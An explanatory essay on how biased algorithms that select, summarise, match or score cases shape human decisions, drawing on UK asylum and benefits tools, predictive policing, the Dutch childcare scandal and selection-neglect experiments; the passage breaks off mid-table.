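# When a biased algorithm prepares the case that a human decides

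## How an algorithm can shape a case before a person decides it

Many decisions about people now happen in two stages. Software first prepares the case by picking out files that need attention, condensing documents, searching for matching records or attaching a score. A person then looks at the result and decides. Courts, prisons, employers and immigration authorities use versions of this arrangement. Laws and policy guidelines tend to treat the person as a safeguard against erroneous or biased output (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*). Research on how well this safeguard works is inconclusive.

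The front-end algorithm is the software in the first stage. The reviewer is the person in the second stage, even if they only confirm a decision. The reviewer works from the case file, which consists of every document, score and summary in front of them and the order in which these appear. The source material is the original transcripts, images and records on which the case file is based.

### An asylum claim, from arrival to signature

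The British asylum system has several of these steps in a single case file. A hypothetical claimant is a boy from Eritrea who reaches England by small boat in 2027, has no papers and says he is 16.

An immigration officer makes the initial age decision. At present the officer judges by appearance and demeanour alone, according to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*. From 2027 the Home Office, the interior ministry, plans to add facial age estimation, which converts a photograph of a face into numbers and uses them to estimate the person's age. The ministry's guide to this use is dated 29 May 2026, according to *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026). Suppose the estimate for a boy is 21 and the officer records him as an adult. Unless he disputes the decision and social workers reassess him, his claim is processed as an adult's.

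Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion for a British digital rights group, describes that route. The claimant gives biometric data and has a short screening interview, then a long substantive interview in which he is meant to explain his whole claim. The Home Office usually records the long interview and has it typed up. It is gradually introducing automated transcription, though how much AI this involves is unclear. The transcript, which can exceed 50 pages, then goes to a decision-maker who may never have met him.

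The ministry uses two more tools at this point, both running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Asylum Case Summarisation writes a summary of the interview transcript, and Asylum Policy Search is a chat interface that answers questions using the ministry's notes on conditions in each country. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* dates the full rollout of the search tool to July 2025 and of the summary tool to April 2026. The claimant gets the transcript and the audio but not the summary, and nobody tells him that the summary exists.

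The decision-maker must consider all the material facts, decide whether the boy fears persecution for a reason that the Refugee Convention covers, judge whether there is a reasonable likelihood of persecution if he returns, and give the decision in writing. If the decision-maker refuses the claim, the boy can ordinarily appeal to a tribunal, which may also use software. Immigration judges have official approval to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to outline cases and summarise evidence, but not for analysis, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*.

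How much a summary influences a decision may depend on how carefully the decision-maker also reads the transcript. A minister's written answer to Parliament, the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), states that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that nobody requires caseworkers to check the tools' output against the source material. These statements can both be true, since a caseworker can read a transcript without comparing the summary with it line by line. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that people with the summary got through transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%. Some of them described the summary as a refresher on the case, which would explain the saving without any loss of care. Less careful reading of the transcript would also explain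 it, and the time saved doesn't show which happened.

### Four kinds of preparatory work

The tools in that file do different jobs, and the job affects what a reviewer could notice.

Selecting means deciding which cases get attention, and in what order. The Home Office has a system for this called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases. UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office* describes it, relying on a Guardian report. When a selection algorithm wrongly passes over a case, there may be no reviewer to notice.

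Summarising means replacing a longer text with a shorter one. The interview summary tool does this, and so does the policy search tool, which writes new text from the country notes. Nothing in a summary shows that a fact has been left out. In the pilot, the designers also omitted references to the transcript to keep the tool simple, so a caseworker who wanted to check a sentence had to search the transcript for its source.

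Matching systems compare a face, a fingerprint or a name with stored records and return the closest candidates. Because the software selects candidates for their similarity, a wrong match looks plausible to the reviewer.

Scoring attaches a number or a recommendation to a person, such as an estimated age, a risk of reoffending, or a "select" next to a job applicant's name. The reviewer can at least see this output and compare it with the rest of the file.

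### How bias enters

Bias here means error that, unlike random error, falls systematically on one group or in one direction. In the Home Office pilot, specialists judged 9% of the interview summaries inaccurate or incomplete, but that rate alone can't show whether the errors were biased. They were biased if they clustered among speakers of one language or mostly lost facts that supported the claim, and random if they were spread evenly over claimants and helped them about as often as they hurt them. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that nobody outside the Home Office knows how the 9% broke down by nationality, language or complexity.

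The distinction between the two is harder to draw once there is a cut-off. Suppose that age estimates are right on average for two groups, with normally distributed errors, but that the standard deviation is two years for one group and four for the other. About 16% of the first group's 16-year-olds will then be estimated to be over 18, compared with about 31% of the second's. Nearly twice the share of 16-year-olds in the second group will therefore be sent to the adult system, even though the estimates are right on average for both groups.

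Much of the trouble in a scoring model can start with the training labels, the recorded outcomes the model learns from. For an experiment in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen built such a model and tried to make it resemble the tools that American courts use before trial. They began with 151,461 felony defendants and kept the 47,141 who had complete records and had been released. They had to exclude detained defendants because nobody knows what those people would have done if released. But if judges had detained one group more readily, the released members of that group are a more heavily filtered sample, and the model learns from that sample. Rearrest also partly reflects where police were looking. Green and Chen left race and gender out of the model, as developers commonly do, but its five inputs included prior arrests, which can carry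 the effects of uneven policing into the model.

The choice of target, meaning what the model is supposed to predict, can also shape a case. Green and Chen's model predicted whether a defendant would "violate" pretrial release, either by being rearrested or by missing court. In their data, 15.0% were rearrested and 20.3% failed to appear. A judge may therefore read a high score as a sign of danger when it reflects a risk of missing a hearing. If one group misses hearings more often, for example because its members lack transport, that group will look more dangerous even if the model's calculations are correct.

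Unequal data quality is the more likely cause of bias when algorithms estimate age from faces. The Greek outlet LiFO's *Η Βρετανία θέλει να βάζει AI να μαντεύει την ηλικία αιτούντων άσυλο* reports on an internal Home Office document about tests of seven algorithms on more than 2.5 million images. Most were good photographs of people with a recorded age, but the few taken at asylum seekers' first contact with officials were often much poorer. The best algorithm was wrong by 4.6 years on average for women and girls from sub-Saharan Africa. That figure is a mean absolute error, which counts overestimates and underestimates alike, so it shows that the algorithm was less accurate for this group but not whether it guessed too old or too young. Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology show overestimates. According to Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data,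 UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies*, algorithms from Cognitec, the Home Office's supplier, put more than half of West African 16-year-olds over 18 in all four of the institute's datasets. Cognitec replied that every algorithm in those tests shows demographic differences, that its own bias is low for its level of accuracy, and that the causes often lie in image quality. The last point may well be right, but photographs taken at ports are worse, so it gives little reassurance about using the algorithms there.

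A language model's summary also depends on the prompt, the written instruction it is given with the transcript. Open Rights Group notes that changing the prompt can significantly alter a summary, and the Home Office has not published the prompts it uses. For example, a model could be told to summarise the basis of the claim or to list inconsistencies in the account. With the second prompt, the summary would list more inconsistencies for a claimant who had a poor interpreter.

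### What happens in the reviewer's head

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for a reviewer's tendency to follow an automated output and neglect other available information. For example, an officer might think the boy looks 15 but write "adult" only because the screen shows "21".

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information and adjust from there. For example, an officer who would have said 16 unaided sees the algorithm's 21 first and settles on 19. Agudo and colleagues argue that the usual public-sector procedure encourages anchoring because the system displays its assessment first, and the official then confirms or modifies it without having stated their own judgment.

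Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and to give it more weight. Even without a computer, an officer who expects adults to pose as children will notice the boy's stubble and overlook what he says about his school year. An estimate of 21 will then seem to prove that he is an adult.

### Measuring whether review corrects anything

A reviewer corrects an error when they bring the final decision closer to what a sound, complete file would have supported. They ratify an error when they approve it, whether or not they examined the case. The override rate, which is the share of cases in which the reviewer departs from the recommendation, is the easiest statistic for agencies to produce, but it is a poor guide to both correction and ratification.

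An override rate doesn't show whether a reviewer is overriding the right recommendations. If an algorithm makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 20 are wrong, a reviewer who overrides exactly those 20 ends with no errors. A reviewer who instead overrides 20 correct ones ends with 40 errors, but has the same override rate of 20%. Officials in Catalonia depart from RisCanvi, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, in only 3.2% of cases, according to a count cited by Agudo and colleagues. They may be rubber-stamping its scores, but the rate doesn't show whether the few overrides were right. A high rate isn't reassuring in itself either. Green and Chen cite research on Kentucky and Virginia, where judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants.

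A more useful measure starts from the gap in outcomes between comparable groups. Call the gap gA when the algorithm's output stands as the decision, and gH after human review. Then

share of the gap removed = 1 − gH/gA.

In an invented example, an automatic cut-off at 18 wrongly classes 50% of 16-year-olds from one region as adults and 30% of those from another, so gA is 20 percentage points. After officers review the cases, the rates are 40% and 30%, so gH is 10 points and the result is 0.5, meaning that review removed half the gap. A result of zero means that review left the gap unchanged, a negative result means that it widened the gap, and a result above 1 means that the gap now runs the other way. When gA is close to zero, small changes in either gap can change the ratio greatly, so it is best not used.

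The definition covers only comparable people, so the example compares people who really are 16. Comparing everyone from each region would mix the algorithm's errors with true differences in age.

The gap can shrink even when errors increase. If the officers had brought both regions to 50%, the measure would show that they had removed the whole gap, but more children would be in adult accommodation than before. The measure therefore has to be reported with the error rates for each group.

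The measure also needs a third set of decisions, the ones people make without the algorithm. Suppose unaided officers would have misclassified 25% of one group and 20% of the other. The reviewed system, at 40% and 30%, has half the algorithm's gap but twice that of the officers alone, with more errors in both groups. Unaided decisions can't be assumed correct either. Of 1,885 people whom British officials judged to be adults in the second half of 2025, later assessments had already found 326 to be children, and 377 decisions were still pending. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) makes the full comparison. Participants had to pick the four people in a given occupation from eight short biographies, with men and women equally represented. The paper compares how often a model alone, people alone and people with the model's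 recommendations picked the right women and the right men. Some models reduced the bias of the combined decisions and others increased it.

The formula fits summaries badly because a summary is not a decision, so there is no gA to observe. The nearest equivalent is to have some reviewers decide from the full transcript and others with the summary, then compare the gaps.

### Two expectations

Some expect people to catch the errors because they know the context. An officer can talk to the boy, and a trained caseworker may know that a date which looks wrong comes from a different calendar. The Home Office takes this view of its age tool. It says the tool "does not replace or overrule human judgment", The Week's *The UK’s AI experiment on children seeking asylum* reports. The Home Office's pilot of the summary tool offers some support for this view. A sample of decisions showed similar quality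 with and without the tool, and no interviewee felt that the summary had influenced a decision.

A researcher at Human Rights Watch replied to the Home Office's assurance by citing automation bias, the tendency of people to approve what an automated system shows them. Alsherif and Deen argue instead that the tools produce text that the caseworker reads before deciding, so signing off on the decision cannot restore what the text left out. Their argument does not depend on anyone being lazy or deferential.

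The pilot is weaker evidence for the first view than it looks. Specialists checked every summary beforehand and withdrew the faulty 9%, so decision-makers never had the chance to catch or miss those errors. The interviews don't make up for this, because people cannot report the influence of a fact they never saw. In Green and Chen's study, laypeople making predictions with a risk score could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's.

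Still, both expectations may be right in different situations. If people can correct an algorithm because they know the context, they should do best when they have information it lacked, like the officer face to face with the boy, and worst when they learn the context mainly from its output, like a caseworker reading its summary of an interview that somebody else conducted.

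## Which cases reach the reviewer

An officer who doubts an algorithm's estimate of a boy's age can look at the boy. Similarly, a reviewer of flagged cases can clear a false alarm, but even a careful reviewer can't correct a missed case, because it is never sent for review.

### A perfect reviewer with an unequal list

Suppose a benefits agency pays two groups of 10,000 claimants, and 5% of claims in each group contain a payment error. An algorithm flags 1,000 people from the first group and 2,000 from the second, regardless of whether their claims contain an error. A reviewer who never makes a mistake then examines all 3,000 files.

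| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 500 | 500 |
| Claims flagged | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors confirmed | 50 | 100 |
| Correct claims cleared | 950 | 1,900 |
| Errors missed | 450 | 400 |

All 3,000 decisions are right, so nobody wrongly loses money. But 20% of the second group's correctly paid claimants had to prove their case, compared with 10% of the first group's. People in the second group whose claims had errors were also twice as likely to be caught. The review removed all of the gap between the groups if the agency measures wrongful loss of benefit, but none of it if the agency measures who had to go through a review.

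Now suppose the agency retrains the algorithm on the reviewer's results. If it counts everyone without a confirmed error as correctly paid, including the 17,000 people nobody checked, the new data show an error rate of 0.5% in the first group and 1% in the second. The retrained model then predicts twice the error rate for the second group. If the agency instead divides confirmed errors by the number of people checked, it gets 5% for both groups (50 of 1,000 and 100 of 2,000), and the model predicts the same rate for both. The reviewer's accuracy doesn't correct the first method, and may even make its result more convincing, since all 150 confirmed errors are real.

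If the agency divides next year's 3,000 checks in proportion to this year's confirmed errors, it will again check 1,000 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, and can expect to confirm 50 and 100 errors respectively. The inequality then repeats without growing. It does grow under slightly different conditions, and the clearest demonstrations come from policing.

### When confirmed cases decide where to look next

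Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to recommend where officers should patrol. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested one such algorithm, PredPol, on the Oakland police department's records of drug crime. They used public health data and the census to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city, then compared those estimates with where the algorithm would have sent police, as Lum explains in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (Human Rights Data Analysis Group, 2016). They estimated that drug users lived in many neighbourhoods, but the algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to poorer neighbourhoods with large minority populations, where police had recorded most of their drug crimes before. *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* (Science News) reports that the algorithm would have targeted Black people at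 roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about equal.

Officers go where the records show the most crime, find some because they are there, and add it to the records that direct the next patrol. Lum and Isaac simulated this loop for Oakland, so their result shows what the algorithm would have done with the city's data, not what happened on its streets. The result also depends on the assumption that people commit drug offences near home.

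Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained mathematically why the loop runs away. Their model has one officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn of red and black balls. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and visits neighbourhood A if it was red or B if it was black. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn. The mix of balls therefore records the crimes found so far and sets the odds of where the officer goes next.

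When the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the mix of balls in the urn settles at a random level that depends on the balls it started with, so the system never detects that the neighbourhoods are alike. Even a slight difference in rates gives a more extreme result. With a crime rate of 10% in A and 11% in B, the urn eventually sends the officer to B every time, with probability 1.

To see why, write the numbers of balls as nA and nB and the crime rates as λA and λB. The chance that the next new ball belongs to B is

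nB λB / (nA λA + nB λB).

If B has half the balls, it gets 52.4% of the new ones. If it has 60%, it gets 62.3%, and if it has 90%, it gets 90.8%. B's share of the new balls is always higher than its share of the old ones, so its total share keeps rising. A fair allocation would have given B about 52% of the patrols.

The officer in this model, like the perfect reviewer in the benefits example, makes no mistakes. Every recorded crime happened, and he finds crime at its true rate wherever he goes, but the allocation still goes wrong.

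Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with the Oakland data. For the two areas with the most recorded incidents, estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first, but the simulation converged on sending 100% there. Including crimes that residents report reduced the error but did not remove it, even on the generous assumption that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere.

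Their remedy is to discard some of the records. If police go to A on 90% of days, the system should discard the records of 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. With equal crime rates, this keeps as many records from A (0.9 × 0.1) as from B (0.1 × 0.9). In the simulations, this brought the urn to the correct proportions and PredPol's predictions close to them, though the predictions stayed noisy. Like comparing confirmation rates for benefit checks, the correction allows for how hard the authority looked. It may fail if police discover or record crime at different rates in different places, as they often do.

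### Outcomes that nobody observes

Comparing confirmation rates works in the benefits example because the flags were unrelated to error. Real flags are usually somewhat related to error, so the flagged people in a group differ from the unflagged, and nobody knows what a review of the unflagged would have found.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines who has a recorded outcome. The paper's main example is bail. Detained defendants have no recorded outcome, so Green and Chen had to leave them out.

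Researchers might try to fill the gap by finding a released defendant with the same age, charge and record as each detained one. But the judge may have noticed something missing from the data, such as a threat made in court or a supportive family in the public seats. The judge may then have had a good reason to detain one defendant and release another who looks identical in the data, which makes the released one a poor stand-in for the other.

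Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, called contraction, relies on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. It takes four steps.

1. Find a lenient judge and a strict one whose defendants are comparable, for instance because the court assigns cases at random. Say that each has 100 defendants, and that the lenient judge releases 90 and the strict one 70.
2. Use the model to rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk.
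3. Remove the 20 with the highest predicted risk, as if the model had detained them. This leaves 70, the same number that the strict judge released.
4. Count how many of those 70 went on to offend, and compare the number with the strict judge's.

If 9 of the 70 people the model would release offended, compared with 12 of the 70 the strict judge released, the model chose better at that level of strictness. The comparison uses only people whose outcomes the court knows. It can't test a release rate above the lenient judge's 90%, and it requires several decision-makers with different thresholds.

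A benefits agency with one algorithm and one cut-off learns outcomes only for the claims the algorithm flags, unless it also checks some unflagged claims at random. It has no equivalent of a lenient judge, whose decisions would supply some of the missing outcomes.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

In the best-known failure of this kind of selection, the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model from 2013 to decide which applications for childcare benefit its staff should examine. According to *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026), the government presented the model as a way to replace officials' discretion with objective scoring, but its design penalised dual nationality and low income. The Dutch data protection authority investigated in 2020 and found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The tax authority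 had also kept records of people's second nationalities, which the regulator treated as a separate breach.

An official reviewed each high-risk application by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. They knew the applicant was under suspicion but had no stated reason that they could check and reject. An official in that position can look for anything irregular, and a childcare claim, with its contracts, hours and invoices, will often contain some irregularity.

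The data protection authority concluded that using nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month. According to O'Sullivan, tens of thousands of families were wrongly accused of fraud.

The model can't account for all of that harm. The tax authority applied the law so strictly that a small error could force a family to repay a whole year's benefit. Biased selection made some families more likely to face these ruinous rules. The committee also criticised ministers, parliament and the courts.

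### Amsterdam's attempt to remove the bias

After the scandal, the city of Amsterdam tried to build a selection model that would treat groups equally. The model, called Smart Check, scored applications for social assistance and flagged some for investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* published a joint account of the project in 2025.

The developers left nationality out of the model, but the first version still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. They then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less, until the difference in their tests had almost disappeared. In 2023 the city tried the model on live applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate,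 and the city ended the project.

The pilot was short, so chance may explain part of the reversal. The result is still useful because Amsterdam measured the bias again after deployment. Reweighting can balance a model's errors on old cases, but new applicants may differ from the people the city investigated in the past.

### The British advances model

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Britain's benefits system, has published more than most agencies about a selection model it uses. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for an advance if they can't wait for their first payment. Since May 2022, the model has used machine learning to score these requests for fraud risk. The department pauses payment on requests above a certain score until a caseworker has looked at them.

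DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, describes a safeguard that the Dutch officials lacked. Caseworkers don't see the score, and they don't know whether the model flagged a request because the department mixes in some low-risk requests at random. They therefore have less reason to presume guilt. This protects the decision on a flagged request but doesn't affect which claimants the model flags.

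An earlier analysis, from February 2024, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information rules. The department had not published the results, arguing that doing so would make the model less effective at controlling fraud. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) notes that the department told the public in its annual report that the results raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination".

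The 2025 assessment, which covers April 2024 to March 2025, gives two ratios between each group and a comparison group. The first compares how often the model refers their requests, and the second compares how often caseworkers refuse the referred requests. Multiplying the two gives a third ratio, which roughly compares how many refusals per applicant follow from the model's referrals.

| Group, and whom DWP compares it with | Referred | Refused once referred | Refusals per applicant |
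|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals, with UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| Aged 16–24, with 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 55–65, with 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Couples, with single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Reported an illness, with no illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The figures for non-UK nationals closely resemble the invented example. The model refers them more than twice as often as UK nationals, and caseworkers refuse about the same share of referrals in both groups. Legitimate non-UK applicants therefore face unnecessary checks at least 2.27 times as often, counted per applicant. The National Audit Office calls this over-referral and may be right, but the two ratios can't establish it. Fraudulent requests may be more common among applications in the name of non-UK nationals, or the model may be overlooking fraud among UK nationals. The random checks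 of low-risk requests could help decide between these explanations if the department published their results by nationality. It has published only the overall figure that the model is 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a random sample.

The evidence of a fault is stronger for applicants aged 55 to 65. The model refers them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, yet caseworkers refuse a much smaller share of the older group's referrals. A model trained on the number of refusals would still rate the older group 1.6 times as risky. The disparity is 49 times for people over 65, but they make up only 0.1% of the data.

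The model also over-refers couples, if referrals should match the level of fraud in a group. It refers couples 83% as often as single people but produces only a fifth as many refusals per applicant among them. The department considers its results for couples good because couples are below single claimants on both ratios, but that is a weak test.

In all these ratios, a referral counts as correct if the caseworker refused the applicant. But referred applicants have to find additional evidence, and some honest people may fail to produce it. If one group has more trouble with documents, its refusals will make the model look more accurate for that group than it is. According to the National Audit Office, the department also feeds review outcomes back into the model to improve it, so a caseworker's mistake can affect which applicants the model refers later.

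DWP decided to retrain the model and keep using it in the meantime, with "minimal concerns" about discrimination. Among its reasons were that a human always makes the decision and that legitimate applicants typically wait only one extra day. That delay is a small harm compared with what happened in the Netherlands, though it may matter to someone who has asked for an advance because they can't pay a bill. The benefit is also modest. DWP told Parliament in a letter that staff had rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, directly saving less than £5 million. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and took no further action (IMA, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

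### Reviews of existing claims

Targeted Case Review, a much larger programme, checks people who already receive Universal Credit. In 2024–25 it covered 924,000 claims. Until recently the department chose some claims at random and the rest using simple rules about behaviour or circumstances that suggested a higher risk of error. An agent asks the claimant for evidence, which is due within two weeks, and then interviews them by telephone. The department may suspend payments if the claimant misses the deadline.

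The department is now testing machine learning to choose the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab objected that the department's earlier tools had disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. The published figures support this for older and non-UK claimants. They are less clear on disability, because the 2025 assessment found that the advances model was less likely to refer people who reported an illness, and reporting an illness isn't the same as having a disability.

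The Lab also claimed that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. The National Audit Office gives a similar figure of 20% for 2024–25, so about 740,000 reviews that year found nothing wrong. It also gives 24% for a random sample of claims, so targeted selection found errors less often than random selection did. The department replies that the two rates can't fairly be compared, because the random exercise counts any error above 10p while the targeted reviews look for large ones. This is a reasonable answer, and it fits the programme's original purpose. DWP's *TCR Update* (2022), an early board paper, describes a plan to compare risk-selected cases with random ones to find "the most lucrative".

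If the department trains a model to find savings, the training won't reward it for selecting people whom the department underpays, even though a review can correct underpayments too. An overall rate of 21% also doesn't reveal any bias, because a programme could find errors in 21% of reviews in every group and still review one group twice as often as another for no good reason.

People under review often understand their selection less than any other part of the process. Jed Meers of the Administrative Fairness Lab told Polish Express, in *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, that most of them had received the right amount but must endure weeks of stress and the threat of losing income to prove it. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of the programme, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants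 and concluded that the programme raises significant questions about fair process. Their interviews can't show how common such experiences are or whether they differ between groups.

The department has told critics of the trial that decisions on selected cases "will always be made by a DWP member of staff". This addresses the fear that software will stop someone's benefit, but not the problem of unequal selection, which happens before any member of staff opens the file. The review work is also more divided than the assurance suggests. By January 2025 a contractor, TP, supplied about 2,600 of the agents who conduct reviews. These agents can collect evidence and interview the claimant, but must leave any decision on entitlement to the department's own employees.

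In October 2026 an opposition MP asked how many claims AI or machine learning had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals the department had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The minister answered, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department doesn't use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". She gave no rates. The advances model refers requests to caseworkers. A Targeted Case Review agent who suspects fraud passes the claim to the counter-fraud team, and because of the word "directly", the minister's answer would be accurate even if a model had picked that claim for review.

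## What a reviewer can infer from an incomplete file

A case that does reach a reviewer may arrive with some of its evidence missing. Suppose the boy from Eritrea told his interviewer that soldiers had come to his school looking for him, but the summary leaves this out. A second boy never mentioned soldiers. If the two summaries read the same, a caseworker who sees nothing else can't tell the boys apart, however carefully she reads.

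### The general limit

The same is true of any file that an algorithm makes from the source material alone. Software can shorten, reorder or reword a transcript, but the result can't contain more evidence about the claim than the transcript did. In symbols, let V be whether the claim is valid, X the source material and Y the file. If the algorithm makes Y from X without separate access to the truth, the three form a chain:

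V → X → Y.

By the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, it follows that

I(V; Y) ≤ I(V; X).

Here I(V; X) is the mutual information, the average amount, in bits, by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about V.

In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell proved a related result about decisions. Y is a garbling of X if a procedure that ignores V, and may be partly random, could produce Y from X. Blackwell showed that Y is a garbling of X exactly when the best use of X does at least as well as the best use of Y in every decision problem. An agency therefore can't avoid the limit by changing how it weighs wrongful refusals against wrongful grants.

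Both results assume a reviewer who makes the best use of the information they have. The limit applies to information lost in the summary. It isn't an argument against summaries in general, because a tired caseworker may well decide better from two accurate pages than from a 50-page transcript.

### One missing fact

Take an invented example in which half of all claims are valid. A particular supporting fact appears in 80% of valid claims and 20% of invalid ones. The algorithm always copies the fact into the file for claimants in group A. For group B it drops the fact half the time, whether or not the claim is valid, perhaps because interpreters phrase it in a way the software handles badly. With 1,000 claims from each group, the files look like this:

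| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, fact in the file | 400 | 200 |
| Invalid, fact in the file | 100 | 50 |
| Valid, fact not in the file | 100 | 300 |
| Invalid, fact not in the file | 400 | 450 |

When the file contains the fact, the probability that the claim is valid is 0.8 in both groups. When it doesn't, the probability is 0.2 for group A (100 of 500) but 0.4 for group B (300 of 750). Bayes' rule gives the same answer for B. The fact is missing from the files of 60% of valid B claims and 90% of invalid ones, so

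P(valid | no fact in file) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4.

When the fact is missing from a file, a reviewer who doesn't know about the filter will put the probability that the claim is valid at 0.2 for everyone, while one who does will use the correct 0.4 for group B. But if both accept only claims with a probability above 0.5, they make the same decisions. Both reject every file without the fact, including 60% of the valid claims in group B and 20% of those in group A.

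The reviewer has to open the source material to correct the decision. Of the 750 group B files without the fact, 250 have it in the transcript (200 valid claims and 50 invalid). If the reviewer finds it there and accepts those 250 claims, group B's results match group A's, and its wrong decisions fall from 350 to 200. Nobody could avoid the remaining 200 with this evidence, because some valid claims never included the fact and some invalid ones did. In terms of the inequality, group B's files carried about 0.09 bits of information about validity, compared with 0.28 bits for group A's.

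Knowing about the filter still helps the reviewer decide which transcripts to open. Opening them avoids one wrong decision for every five group B files without the fact, and none in group A. This knowledge can also change decisions if the threshold is lower. If an agency accepts anything above 0.3, as might suit an asylum system that requires only a "reasonable likelihood" of persecution, the informed reviewer would accept every claim from group B. That would save 300 valid claims from rejection but also let in 450 invalid ones, and the reviewer still couldn't tell them apart.

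### Whether people allow for what they can't see

The informed reviewer had to remember that some facts never reach the file and work out what their absence meant. Economists use the term "selection neglect" for the failure to do this, when people treat the evidence they see as if it were all the evidence and ignore how it was selected.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) measured selection neglect in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the side of that guess, and added others only if there were fewer than three. Participants had to pass a test on this rule before they began. After guessing "above", they could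 therefore infer that any hidden number was below 100, and 70 on average.

In one round, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Counting each of the two hidden numbers as 70 lowers the average to 110, which happened to be the true answer. A control group had the same information but also saw the 70s on the screen. Its mean estimate was 109.8, compared with 119.4 for the group with hidden numbers.

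To compare rounds, Enke put each estimate b on a scale between the correct inference, bB, and the plain average of the visible numbers, bN. Leaving out random error,

b = (1 − χ)bB + χbN,

so χ is 0 for someone who adjusts fully and 1 for someone who doesn't adjust at all. The average was 0.49 among the 74 people with hidden numbers. It would be easy to conclude that people adjust about halfway, but few of them did. When Enke added two similar groups, 53% of participants answered consistently enough to classify, and 87% of those adjusted either fully or not at all. If case reviewers divide in the same way, two of them could read the same group B file and come away with 0.2 and 0.4, and hardly anyone would land in between.

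Inability to do the sums explains little of this. Almost 80% of participants gave the right answer when Enke asked them directly for the expected average of numbers that were all above, or all below, 100. His other experiments suggest that for many people the hidden numbers simply didn't come to mind:

- When the computer hid numbers at random, so that there was no selection to correct for, many people still averaged only what they saw.
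- When the visible numbers were harder to average but the hidden ones just as easy to infer, χ was 0.2 to 0.3 higher.
- A one-sentence hint to pay attention to the numbers not on the screen cut the average χ from 0.50 to 0.30.
- Six practice rounds with feedback made no detectable difference.

The second result is the most worrying for case files, because a caseworker busy reconciling dates and place names may have little attention left for what the file lacks. The result may not fully apply to caseworkers, though, since the participants were averaging numbers, and a caseworker has training and a transcript to consult.

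### Exact rules and vague warnings

Other researchers have since found selection neglect in different settings. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024), for instance, found strong evidence of it in an investment game where people learned from others' results. But it isn't universal, and the exceptions help show what a reviewer would need to know.

In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (2022), López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas gave each participant a virtual urn in which 10%, 40% or 60% of the balls were red, each equally likely. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls and showed every red one but only 10% of the blue ones, and the participant guessed the share of red balls in the urn. The three versions of the experiment, with 62 people in each, differed only in what participants knew about this filter.

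| What participants knew | Guesses of 60% red |
|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% |
| That some draws were hidden, but not the rule | 53.1% |
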